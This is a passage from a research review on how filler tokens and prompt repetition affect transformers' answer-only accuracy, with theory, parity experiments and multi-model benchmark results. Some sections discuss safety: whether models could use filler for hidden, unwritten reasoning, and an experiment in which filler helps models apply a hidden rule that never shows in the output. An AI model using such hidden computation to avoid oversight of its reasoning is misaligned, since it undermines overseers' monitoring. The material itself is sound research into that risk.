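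They can't prove any separation for logarithmic precision. That would require a TC0 problem that needs larger circuits than those that simulate a transformer without filler. Simulating attention between all pairs of tokens alone takes about $n^2$ wires, and the best known lower bounds for TC0 are smaller than that. Proving stronger bounds is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

This gap in the theory covers the more practical case. London and Kanade note that a model that stores its numbers in the standard 32 bits almost always has more than logarithmic precision for any realistic input. Developers often compress models to 8 or 4 bits, but compressing only the weights doesn't reduce a model to AC0 if the values it computes keep enough precision and its feed-forward layers can still apply exact thresholds. For most models in use, then, nobody has proved that filler lets them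 solve anything they couldn't solve without it.

### The parity experiment

The theory could not settle the case of logarithmic precision, so London and Kanade tested it by training small GPT-2-style models with two layers and four attention heads. They chose the task of computing the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits, because earlier work had found parity hard for transformers. One version answered immediately with causal masking, another answered immediately without it, and a third had causal masking and as many filler tokens as there were bits.

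They suspected that causal masking was the obstacle. In the two-layer threshold circuit for parity, every gate in the first layer reads the whole string. Under causal masking, only the last token can do that, so a model without filler has only one position to compute the circuit's $n$ first-layer gates. Filler tokens come after the string, so all of them can read it.

None of the models learned parity at any length when trained on the final answer alone. London and Kanade therefore added targets for the intermediate steps, as Pfau and colleagues had done. For the filler tokens, and for the tokens of the model without a mask, the targets were the threshold values $t_j$. The causally masked model without filler can't compute those values before the last token, so the target for each of its tokens was the parity of the string so far.

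Averaged over three runs, the causally masked model without filler had fallen to chance accuracy by 100 bits. The model without a mask stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, which supports the masking explanation. The model with filler did even better. London and Kanade think separate positions for partial results make attention easier to learn.

The result is good evidence that a shallow model can use filler when its training specifies what each filler token should compute. It is weaker evidence about the effect of filler itself, because the masked models with and without filler had different intermediate targets. One learned a parallel method and the other a serial one, which is poorly suited to a two-layer model.

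### From the proofs to a trained large model

The theorems can't explain why fifty dots help DeepSeek V3 with a sum. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any task with a maximum input length is in AC0, since a large enough circuit could store every answer, so knowing a task's complexity class doesn't directly tell us anything about a twenty-token question followed by fifty dots. The proofs also use a lot of filler. London and Kanade write that a model may need orders of magnitude more filler tokens than input tokens, and Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that existing proofs don't establish the smallest number that would solve a given problem.

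Svete and colleagues found that their main results hold under many different assumptions. With enough filler, the problems a model can solve depend on its precision and depth, not on the type of attention or the length of the vectors, as long as each position has enough bits to identify it. But they only conjecture that realistic transformers without filler cannot solve every problem in these classes. They also warn that the results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers of real models, because their proofs rely on fixed-point numbers, which round in a regular way.

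A larger difficulty is that the proofs set the weights by hand. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. For example, parity is in TC0, so a transformer with filler can compute it, yet London and Kanade's model never learned it without step-by-step targets.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including those based on AC0 and TC0, with how well trained models performed when answering in a single pass. The theories' predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than their predictions that a task is easy. On parity, small transformers failed to fit even their training data, which points to a problem with training rather than capacity. Large pretrained models also behaved differently from small models trained from scratch, so results from a proof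 or a 34-million-parameter Llama may not transfer to the large ones.

London and Kanade conclude from their results that the risk of models using filler for deceptive reasoning is limited. They argue that filler helps only with parallel problems and that training data mostly shows reasoning in sequence, so they expect a model to write meaningful tokens by default. The first reason holds within the theory. The second is weaker now that large models gain from filler without special training, although gaining from dots in a test doesn't show that a model would write them on its own.

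The upper limit is the theoretical result that transfers best, because it holds whatever weights the model has learned. But it does not specify how many dependent steps a 61-layer model can fit into one pass, so filler could still help such a model with problems that need only a few.

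## 2023 to 2026: repeating the problem

Repeating the problem gives a model extra token positions, as dots do, and also lets it reread each part after seeing the rest. Pfau's 2SUM-Transform task could not separate these two benefits. Most researchers who studied repetition in large models wanted better prompts. They tested many models and tasks, but were less strict than the filler researchers about preventing written reasoning.

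### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a question, then the words "Read the question again:" and the question a second time. They tested this on 14 datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. In their "vanilla" condition, the prompt specified the format of the final answer but did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

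The clearest gains came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. When the prompt repeated the question, its vanilla score rose from 19.5% to 24.8% on GSM8K and from 31.3% to 42.3% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The same model scored 59% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt, so it was probably answering most vanilla questions directly. Two Llama 2 models without instruction training gained in 13 of 14 vanilla arithmetic tests, though some gains were tiny.

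ChatGPT's results are harder to interpret because it wrote out reasoning whether or not it was told to. It therefore scored about the same on GSM8K with the vanilla prompt (77.8%) as with the step-by-step one (78.8%). Repetition lowered its vanilla score on seven of the 14 datasets, including from 63.8% to 59.5% on AQuA. Xu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had seen these datasets with worked solutions during training, and that the added instruction disrupted a learned pattern. On a coin-flip puzzle that ChatGPT did answer directly, repetition raised its score from 52.0% to 57.2%, but guessing would give about 50%.

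Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings of the question and then fell. To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured how likely Llama 2 was to produce different continuations. With each extra reading, the model became more likely to write the question again. Beyond two readings, it also became less likely overall to write the correct solution.

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Asking Again and Again*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets, stating each question one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 points. A Friedman test, which checks whether repeated measurements differ consistently, gave p = 0.70 across all models and settings, which is no evidence of a general effect.

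Xu's team repeated the whole problem, while Shaier's repeated only the question, which in most settings followed a passage containing the answer. When the question comes after the passage, the question's tokens can already attend to everything they need on first reading. The passage's tokens cannot attend to the question, even when it is repeated. Shaier's tasks also left less room for improvement, since every model scored at least 88% on SQuAD with the passage in the prompt, and no setting required the multi-step arithmetic on which text-davinci-003 had improved most.

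Shaier's "closed-book" setting is closer to Xu's design because it had no passage, so repeating the question meant repeating the whole prompt. The largest gains appeared in this setting. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24% to 30% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, and Phi-4 rose from 37% to 41% on SQuAD. But GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, and stating the question five times instead of once raised accuracy by less than one point on average across the five models and three datasets. Most closed-book questions are short requests for a fact, and repeating the question can't supply a fact the model lacks.

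### Two copies of the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) used an even simpler method. They sent the entire prompt twice, including the instruction on answer format, with nothing in between. In February and March 2025, they tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and told the models not to reason.

Their seven benchmarks were ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and two tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two versions, one with the question first and one with the answer options first. That made ten tests per model and 70 in all. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if McNemar's test gave p < 0.1.

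Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. At this threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so it can't explain the pattern. But the choice of tests makes the total look more impressive. Fourteen tests used the two custom tasks, which the researchers designed to demonstrate the method and on which every model gained strongly. If all 14 showed significant gains, so did 33 of the other 56. Of those 56, 21 put the answer options before the question, an order that is unusual in practice and favours repetition.

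They also ran 28 tests in which they encouraged the models to think step by step. Repetition significantly raised accuracy in five, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in 22. The researchers had expected this, because models that reason in writing often begin by restating the problem, which gives them a second copy of it.

### How strict "do not reason" was

Telling a model not to reason is less strict than forcing it to answer immediately, as Baherwani's team did by starting the model's reply with "Answer:". A model that is only told not to reason can still write a few lines of working first. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) shows that whether it does so depends on the form of the question. When the same maths questions were rewritten to require an open-ended answer, none of the responses consisted of the answer alone. Models answered directly more readily when the prompt contained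 a candidate answer to choose or check.

The multiple-choice benchmarks are therefore probably closer to an answer-only test than GSM8K and MATH. Even on the maths benchmarks, extra written reasoning is unlikely to have caused the gains, because Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition did not make the models' outputs longer. A model may have written some working both with and without repetition, and made better use of it when the problem was repeated.

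### The reading-order explanation

Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gains to causal masking. One of their questions asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound, and the first option is oxygen and nitrogen in air. In the options-first version, the model processes that option before the question. Its vectors for "air" may encode various facts about air, but they can't encode whether air fits the question. In the second copy, the options come after the first copy's question, so the model can evaluate each option as it processes it.

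When the question comes first, the options' tokens can already attend to it in the first copy. Only the question's tokens can't attend to the options, which should matter less. The explanation therefore predicts that repetition helps options-first prompts more than question-first prompts, and the researchers found this. The comparison is good evidence because both versions contain the same words and gain the same number of tokens from repetition.

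Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33% on NameIndex, one of the two custom tasks, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. With one copy, nothing before the question indicates that the names' order matters, though a model could in principle number every name on first reading and look up number 25 at the end. In the second copy, the tokens of each name can attend to the question in the first copy, so the model can work out which name is 25th before it has to answer. The other custom task, MiddleMatch, also puts the question last. Its prompt lists 40 names or numbers with many repeats, then asks which one appears directly between two others.

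Xu and colleagues had proposed the same explanation in 2023 and looked for evidence of it in Llama 2's attention. Tokens in the second copy of the question attended to words in the first copy that come later in the question, which causal masking prevents when the question appears only once. Repetition also raised the share of attention on the question while the model wrote its answer, from 0.32 to 0.40. These results show that the model attends to later words, but not that doing so raises accuracy.

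One of Shaier's results counts against the reading-order explanation. If the question comes both before and after the passage, the passage's tokens can attend to it, so under this explanation accuracy should be higher than with the question only at the end. Accuracy was nearly identical. The likely reason is that these tasks mostly require finding a phrase in the passage, which attention can do from the end of the prompt however the model first processed the passage. Order matters more for tasks that require work at many positions, such as counting through a list or judging each option.

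### The padding control

Repeating a prompt doubles its length, so the gain could come from length alone. To test this, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with enough periods to match its length, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the periods and answer the question above. This padding did not improve performance.

The result shows that extra length is not enough to produce the gains under these prompts. It is weaker evidence that the models could not compute anything useful over extra positions. DeepSeek V3 was one of the seven models, and in Brauer's tests dots nearly doubled its accuracy on systems of equations. The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this:

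- **Examples.** Brauer's prompts included solved problems with dots, while the padding template had none, and some filler that helps a Qwen model when there are examples hurts it when there are none.
- **Instructions.** The padding prompt called the periods irrelevant and told the model to ignore them. The model may have done so, or the extra sentence may have had an effect of its own.
- **Tasks.** Brauer's tasks break down into a few short recalls and calculations. School science questions depend more on knowledge, and extra computation can't supply a missing fact.

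If the researchers matched the two prompts by character count, the padded prompt may also have contained fewer tokens, because many tokenizers merge a run of periods into one token.

A more basic problem with the padding control is that a model processes dots and words differently. When it reads "tungsten" a second time, it may recall the atomic number more easily than it would at a dot, because it has a strong learned association with the word. A second copy of the problem could therefore help through extra computation even if equally long padding did nothing. The control separates the effect of the repeated words from the effect of length, but it can't determine whether the words improve the model's representation of the problem or are better positions for calculating the answer.

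### Which parts of a prompt are worth repeating

If reading order is the main cause, repeating a few important words might be nearly as useful as repeating everything. It would also cost less. Full repetition doubles the size of the KV cache and roughly quadruples the computation for attention while the model reads the prompt. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, developed a method that repeats only some of the tokens. They choose the tokens that the model found hardest to predict from the text before them, using the score

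$$\mathrm{NLL}(t_i) = -\log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t_i$ after reading everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. The idea is that the surrounding text already carries most of the information in a predictable token, so repeating it adds little.

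Computing these scores exactly would take a full forward pass, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the high-scoring tokens from the model's middle layers. The method then adds those tokens to the prompt after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens:". For a question about what happens after farmers hunt all the hawks in their area, the repeated words included "chickens", "hunted", "mice" and "replace".

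The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. The last column shows the results of repeating about 15% of the tokens.

| Benchmark | One copy | Full repetition | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
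| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

Full repetition lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by only half a point on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU drop is too large to be sampling noise, since the test has about 14,000 questions. Full repetition also lowered Gemma 4 E4B's MMLU score from 74.0% to 72.9%, but raised Llama 3.2-3B's by 0.7 points. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt can distract a model from the relevant parts, but they did not test this separately.

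These losses don't contradict Leviathan's 47 wins and no losses, because Widjaja's models were far smaller than most of Leviathan's and could write up to 1,000 tokens per answer, or 3,000 on GSM8K. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores 84% on GSM8K is almost certainly reasoning in writing. The results therefore measure how repetition affects small models that can write freely, not the uplift for an answer-only model.

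On ARC-Challenge, repeating the least predictable tokens gave the best results overall, while repeating random or highly predictable tokens helped much less. Since the number of extra positions was similar, the benefit must depend on which words are repeated. Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy also rose when the repeated text kept more of its context, from 61.5% with isolated tokens to 64.6% with whole words and 66.0% with a neighbouring word on each side.

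Repeating more tokens was not always better. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge did not rise steadily with the share of tokens repeated, and the researchers settled on 15%. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, repeating all the tokens raised Qwen's score by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 points at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000. At that length, repeating 30% of the tokens, with some of their context, raised the score by 0.9 points.

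### Better reading and extra computation

In one comparison, Widjaja and colleagues tested whether the model needs the first copy once it has read the second. They processed both copies, then deleted the first copy's keys and values, so the model had to answer from the second copy alone. If repetition helped only because the second copy held a better reading of the whole problem, the deletion should reduce accuracy only slightly. On ARC-Challenge and MedQA, the model kept at least half of its gain from repetition. On other tasks it did much worse than with a single copy, falling to 76.6% on GSM8K and 22.0% on MMLU-Pro. The model apparently draws on both copies, though these runs used separate decoding code that may account for part of the drop.

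Leviathan and colleagues also found that three copies did about as well as two on most tasks, but often much better on NameIndex and MiddleMatch. Reading order does not explain this extra gain, because by the end of the second copy the model has already processed every name after seeing the question. The third copy may help because its tokens can attend to names processed this way, or because it offers more positions for locating the right name.

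Reading order explains the largest gains well, since they appear when the question comes after a long list or a set of options and shrink when the question comes first. Extra computation is a more plausible source of gain for short problems that state the question early, such as the tungsten sum, where the model would learn little new from a second reading. None of the experiments by Xu, Shaier, Leviathan or Widjaja isolates the effect of extra computation.

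Tests that force an immediate answer come closer to isolating the effect of extra computation, because the model can't write out its working. Baherwani and colleagues report that Greenblatt, in tests from December 2025, found gains from repeating the question as well as from filler. They did not test repeated questions themselves, but list them as a natural extension of their experiments. Since Greenblatt's problems were mathematical and his models had no chain of thought, these gains are the best candidate for an effect of extra computation. But repeating the question also changes the order in which the model reads the text, so even these tests can't separate the gain due to reading order from the gain due to extra computation.

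## 2025 to 2026: how much large models gain from filler

Ryan Greenblatt's tests in December 2025 showed that the null results of 2023 did not hold for recent commercial models. Brauer and colleagues' summary of his tests lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that gained. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens between the question and the answer.

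A multi-hop question chains several facts, so the model needs one answer before it can recall the next. One example on Redwood Research's blog asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. To answer this two-hop question, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In the blog post, Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, while Opus 4 scores 31% and 7%. Brauer and colleagues report the same 34% with filler, so the post's figures probably include whatever help filler gave.

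A gain on three-hop questions is surprising because the hops are serial and filler adds almost no depth. But Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of these questions without filler, which suggests that a single pass has enough layers for three lookups at least sometimes. Filler could help by making each lookup more reliable, for example by letting the model attempt the same recall at several positions. The three-hop scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

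### Small open models on multiple-choice questions

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, had reported gains in much smaller models a few months earlier. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, with no solved examples in the prompt. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 copies of a space, newline, tab, period, dash or padding token directly before the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so the model wrote nothing and couldn't reason in words.

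The table gives accuracy in per cent without filler and with the best number of spaces for each model.

| Model | MMLU, no filler | MMLU, spaces | ARC, no filler | ARC, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0 | 57.8 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7 | 78.7 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.4 |

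Only Llama and the smallest model, SmolLM2, gained clearly. SmolLM2 gained as much as 12.4 points with its best filler type. The Qwen scores on ARC changed by one or two questions out of 1,172, and choosing the best filler length after seeing the scores slightly favours filler. A sixth model, OLMo-2 13B, scored about one point higher on ARC with 64 newlines once its developers had trained it to follow instructions.

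Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit most because extra positions make up for their limited parameters. Goyal's results suggested the opposite, since the largest gain from pause tokens disappeared in the smaller model. SmolLM2's scores may also have a simpler explanation. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a model at 43% is handling many questions badly. Anything that makes it choose answer letters more sensibly could raise its score without more computation on the problem.

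*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long runs of meaningless tokens improve performance, particularly on reasoning tasks, and attributes the gain to the way they scale and shift the activations at meaningful tokens. Baherwani and colleagues note that the paper's researchers reproduced such gains by changing the activations directly, without filler. Because causal masking lets filler affect only the tokens after it, this explanation fits filler that precedes part of the problem better than filler that follows all of it.

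Very long filler lowered Llama's MMLU score from 64.4% with 1,024 spaces to 32.5% with 2,048 and 25.7% with 8,192, about what guessing would give. Jang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely such long repetitions appear in training data. Filler after the word "Answer:" also sharply lowered accuracy on their maths tests, probably because a model that has just read a row of spaces tends to predict another space.

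### Four tasks on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate value so they could later look for it inside the model. Each prompt had five solved examples containing the same filler as the question.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Two-fact addition | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
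| Letter position | last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | see below | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Lack of knowledge can explain few of the errors in the one-fact task, because Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked for the fact alone. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 still missed 46% of the sums, so it often knew a fact, such as Mozart's age at death, but failed to recall it and add a number to it in one pass.

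Solving systems of equations requires no recall. One problem gives bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, along with irrelevant variables, and asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 in turn. Every filler length that Brauer and colleagues tried gave a statistically significant gain on this task. The two models' scores are not comparable, because Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version with smaller constants and a multiplier that was always 2.

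This large gain on a serial task may still fit the idea that filler adds only parallel computation. The chain has just four steps, and DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the problems without filler, so some of its 61 layers are enough for the whole chain. The question also comes last, so without filler the model has very few positions in which to find the definitions it needs, and filler adds many more.

The two-fact sums gained least on DeepSeek V3, a net 3 points. Counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, and McNemar's test gave p ≈ 0.0005, which implies that roughly 80 answers went from right to wrong. Filler therefore changes the model's computation on many more than 3% of problems, and it sometimes disrupts a calculation that would have succeeded.

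Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, gained little. Its score on the letter task rose from 43% to 47%, and its addition scores did not improve. Brauer and colleagues conclude that not all models show the effect, even among those of this size and type.

### Filler length and order

The accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 rose with filler length, levelled off, and then fell when the filler became very long. On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% accuracy with 100 to 500 filler symbols, and whether the symbols were dots, numbers or letters made little difference.

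The order of the filler mattered. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the counting or alphabet sequence, accuracy on one-fact addition levelled off at roughly 62%, about 10 points lower than with the ordered sequence but still above the 54% baseline. They infer that the filler's content is unimportant as long as the sequence doesn't disrupt the model. A scrambled sequence might use up some of the model's capacity because each next symbol is unpredictable, though their experiments don't test this directly.

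Brauer and colleagues measure filler length in symbols, not tokens, which complicates comparisons between filler types of the same stated length. In their prompts a dot is one token but "5" is two, so 50 numbers give the model about twice as many positions as 50 dots.

### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 13 models and three synthetic tasks. All settings within a task used the same 1,000 problems:

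- **Multiplication** of two four-digit numbers. Most of the models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, and five-digit problems are beyond them.
- **Nested arithmetic** with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division, so the answer is 6.
- **Variable counting**, in which the model reads a short piece of code and reports how many distinct variables receive a value.

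The cross-model comparison leaves out variable counting because most of the models already solve nearly all of those problems. For the other two tasks, each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table gives selected results in per cent.

| Model | Arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | +11.2 | 71.8 → 81.8 | +10.0 |
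| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | +10.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | +8.7 | 61.0 → 65.8 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | −1.8 | 70.6 → 77.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | +0.6 | 77.0 → 82.7 | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | −0.6 | 92.0 → 95.1 | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | +1.5 | 42.2 → 39.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | −1.3 | 69.6 → 69.2 | −0.4 |

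Baherwani and colleagues label the margins on these scores as 95% confidence intervals, but the numbers match one standard error. They give ±1.6 for Opus 4.5's 45.8%, while a 95% interval for 1,000 problems would be about ±3.1. For most of these models, a change of less than about 4 points could therefore be noise, although using the same problems in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The arithmetic gains for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are well above that threshold. GLM-5's changes are not significant on either task.

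Many of these models gained on multiplication, but only the Claude and Gemini models gained on nested arithmetic, and none of the open-weights models did. The comparison also covers only one kind of filler. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting as filler, but on the variable counting task it gained from all 17 filler types the researchers tried.

### How the best filler depends on the prompt

Six of the 17 types are number sequences: counting, Fibonacci numbers, primes, squares, digits of pi and random numbers. Six are word lists, such as animals, fruits and US states. The others are the alphabet, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", the word "pause" repeated, ellipses and strings of random characters. The researchers adjusted the length of each sequence so that it had about the same number of tokens in each model's tokenizer.

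On Qwen3-235B, the ranking of these filler types reversed when the prompt contained solved examples. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful types for multiplication without examples, but among the most useful with five or ten. The table summarises the effect of 100 filler tokens on four-digit multiplication.

| Solved examples | Average change across 17 types (points) | Standard deviation across types | Types that helped |
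|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 |

Without examples, a bad choice of filler can lower accuracy by many points. With examples, the types differ by only about a point, so the second half of the reversal rests on small differences. At another filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy without examples. With ten examples, all 17 raised it, by 2.1 points on average.

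Baherwani and colleagues conclude that filler type and context jointly determine the effect, and that attention must play a key role. One likely reason for the joint effect is that the examples show the model what the filler is for. Without them, the model could mistake a string of random digits after a multiplication problem for part of the question or a botched answer. Ten examples of the same string followed by a correct product show that it is a harmless part of the format.

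Claude Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to the type of filler. With ten examples, nearly all 17 types raised its accuracy and none lowered it, with counting working best. Random characters helped on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

### The collapse of Qwen3.5-397B

Filler can sharply lower accuracy even when the prompt has examples, as it did for Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers ran this model on their own hardware, where it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and none without them. Adding 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers, ellipses or digits of pi to the ten-example prompt raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points, while the same amount of counting lowered it by 1.4. Eight other types of filler, including animals, fruits, colours and the NATO alphabet, lowered accuracy to below 2%.

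On the products, the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs. When the researchers mixed Fibonacci numbers with animal names, any mixture with at least 25% animal names led to outputs so long that the server timed out. The animal names apparently shifted the model into a different mode of responding. The animal list isn't harmful in general, since it helped Qwen3-235B on variable counting.

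This collapse makes both gains and losses from filler harder to interpret. If filler can change how a model responds enough to lower accuracy by 90 points, it might also raise accuracy by a few points by making the model follow the format better. The result also depends on how a provider serves the model. Through a commercial interface, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler, and counting made almost no difference.

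### Why Opus 4.6's 30-point gain is unreliable

Baherwani and colleagues measured the largest change in Claude Opus 4.6, whose arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with counting filler. Most of this gain is probably an artefact of which answers they could include in the score.

For most models, the researchers put the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's reply, so it had to give a number next. The interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this, so the model had to write the counting sequence itself. In about 90% of its outputs, it also wrote out some reasoning. The researchers discarded those outputs because they no longer measured answer-only accuracy.

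The resulting selection effect can be large. Suppose a model can solve 460 of 1,000 problems immediately. If it writes out its working on the 900 hardest, it might get 92 of the remaining 100 right, because nearly all of them are among the 460. Its score on immediate answers would rise from 46% to 92% even though its ability to answer immediately had not improved.

The margins of error on Opus 4.6's scores fit this explanation. They imply that about 400 problems remained without filler and fewer than 100 with it, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. In another configuration, 68% of the model's outputs contained reasoning and accuracy on the rest was 80.8%, so accuracy was lower when fewer outputs were excluded.

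Opus 4.5's interface allows both methods, so the distortion can be measured directly. When the model wrote its own counting sequence, it reasoned in words in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the others. When the researchers supplied the filler and the answer prefix, it reasoned in words in 0.3% of outputs and scored 57.0%. The baseline was 45.8%, so the gain was about 22 points when the model wrote the filler and about 11 when the researchers supplied it, which means selection nearly doubled the apparent gain.

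The same problem affects GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, whose interfaces also don't allow the answer prefix. Opus 4.6's multiplication score, which rose from 65.7% to 72.8%, is probably more reliable than its arithmetic score. Its error margins are about the size expected from a full set of 1,000 problems, so few outputs can have dropped out.

### Controls for position and instructions

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether something other than filler after the question could explain the gain in Opus 4.5. They used the repeated word "pause" as filler, with ten solved examples.

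| Set-up | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, no mention of it in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| Filler written by the model | 82.0% | 53.5% |

Filler before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, which is within the noise, so prompt length alone cannot explain the gains from filler. Brauer's tests on open models gave the same result. Removing the instruction that mentioned filler also made no difference, so Opus 4.5 does not need to be told to use the extra tokens.

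Solved examples could also help by teaching the model to expect a pause before the answer. Brauer and colleagues argue that the examples can't explain the gain, because their structure is the same in every condition while the gain varies with the type, length and position of the filler. The examples may still be necessary for filler to help.

### When the model writes its own filler

Opus 4.5 did as well with filler it wrote itself as with prefilled filler. The differences of 1.3 points on multiplication and 1.0 on arithmetic are within the noise, although Baherwani and colleagues describe self-generated filler as the most effective set-up. The error margins on these scores are what nearly 1,000 problems would give, so hardly any outputs were excluded. Writing "pause" repeatedly apparently didn't lead the model to reason in words, whereas writing the numbers from 1 to 100 often did.

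Brauer and colleagues found something similar with Kimi K2.5, the reasoning model they had asked to produce its own filler. On systems of equations, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 numbers. Numbers may have helped more than dots partly because they take up more tokens. With prefilled filler, accuracy rose from 31% to 46% on this task and from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition. The prefilled runs also included an empty reasoning block, which kept the model from writing out its usual reasoning.

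Selection bias is less of a concern for Kimi K2.5 than for Opus 4.6, because only 1% of Kimi's attempts contained written reasoning. Most of the excluded attempts skipped the filler and answered immediately. If Kimi did this mainly on easy problems, the remaining problems were harder than average, and the scores with filler understate the gain.

These results make the ability more relevant to safety because a model can benefit from filler it writes itself, though in both experiments the researchers asked for the filler.

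### A hidden rule on top of the main task

Filler can also help with a calculation that never appears in the output. Baherwani and colleagues told models to solve a multiplication problem but reply "N/A" if the product satisfied a hidden rule. The easiest rule was that the product is odd. The harder ones were that the product leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and that four times the product leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7.

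With filler, Opus 4.5 applied the easy rule correctly to 44.5% of the odd products, compared with 33.5% without it. Its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. Its gains on the harder rules, from 8.7% to 10.0% and from 0.3% to 1.2%, were not significant.

Qwen3-235B's results are larger but harder to interpret. Without filler it never replied "N/A". With filler it did so for 98.8% of the odd products and for 39.0% of those covered by the rule about 3. But its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1% under the rule about odd products and from 69.8% to 44.5% under the rule about 3. Telling whether a product is odd only requires checking that both factors are odd, so the jump from 0% to 98.8% looks more like the model starting to follow the instruction than gaining the capacity to compute it. Opus 4.5's smaller gain is better evidence of extra computation because the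 model already succeeded part of the time without filler and its accuracy on the main task did not fall.

### Where filler does not help

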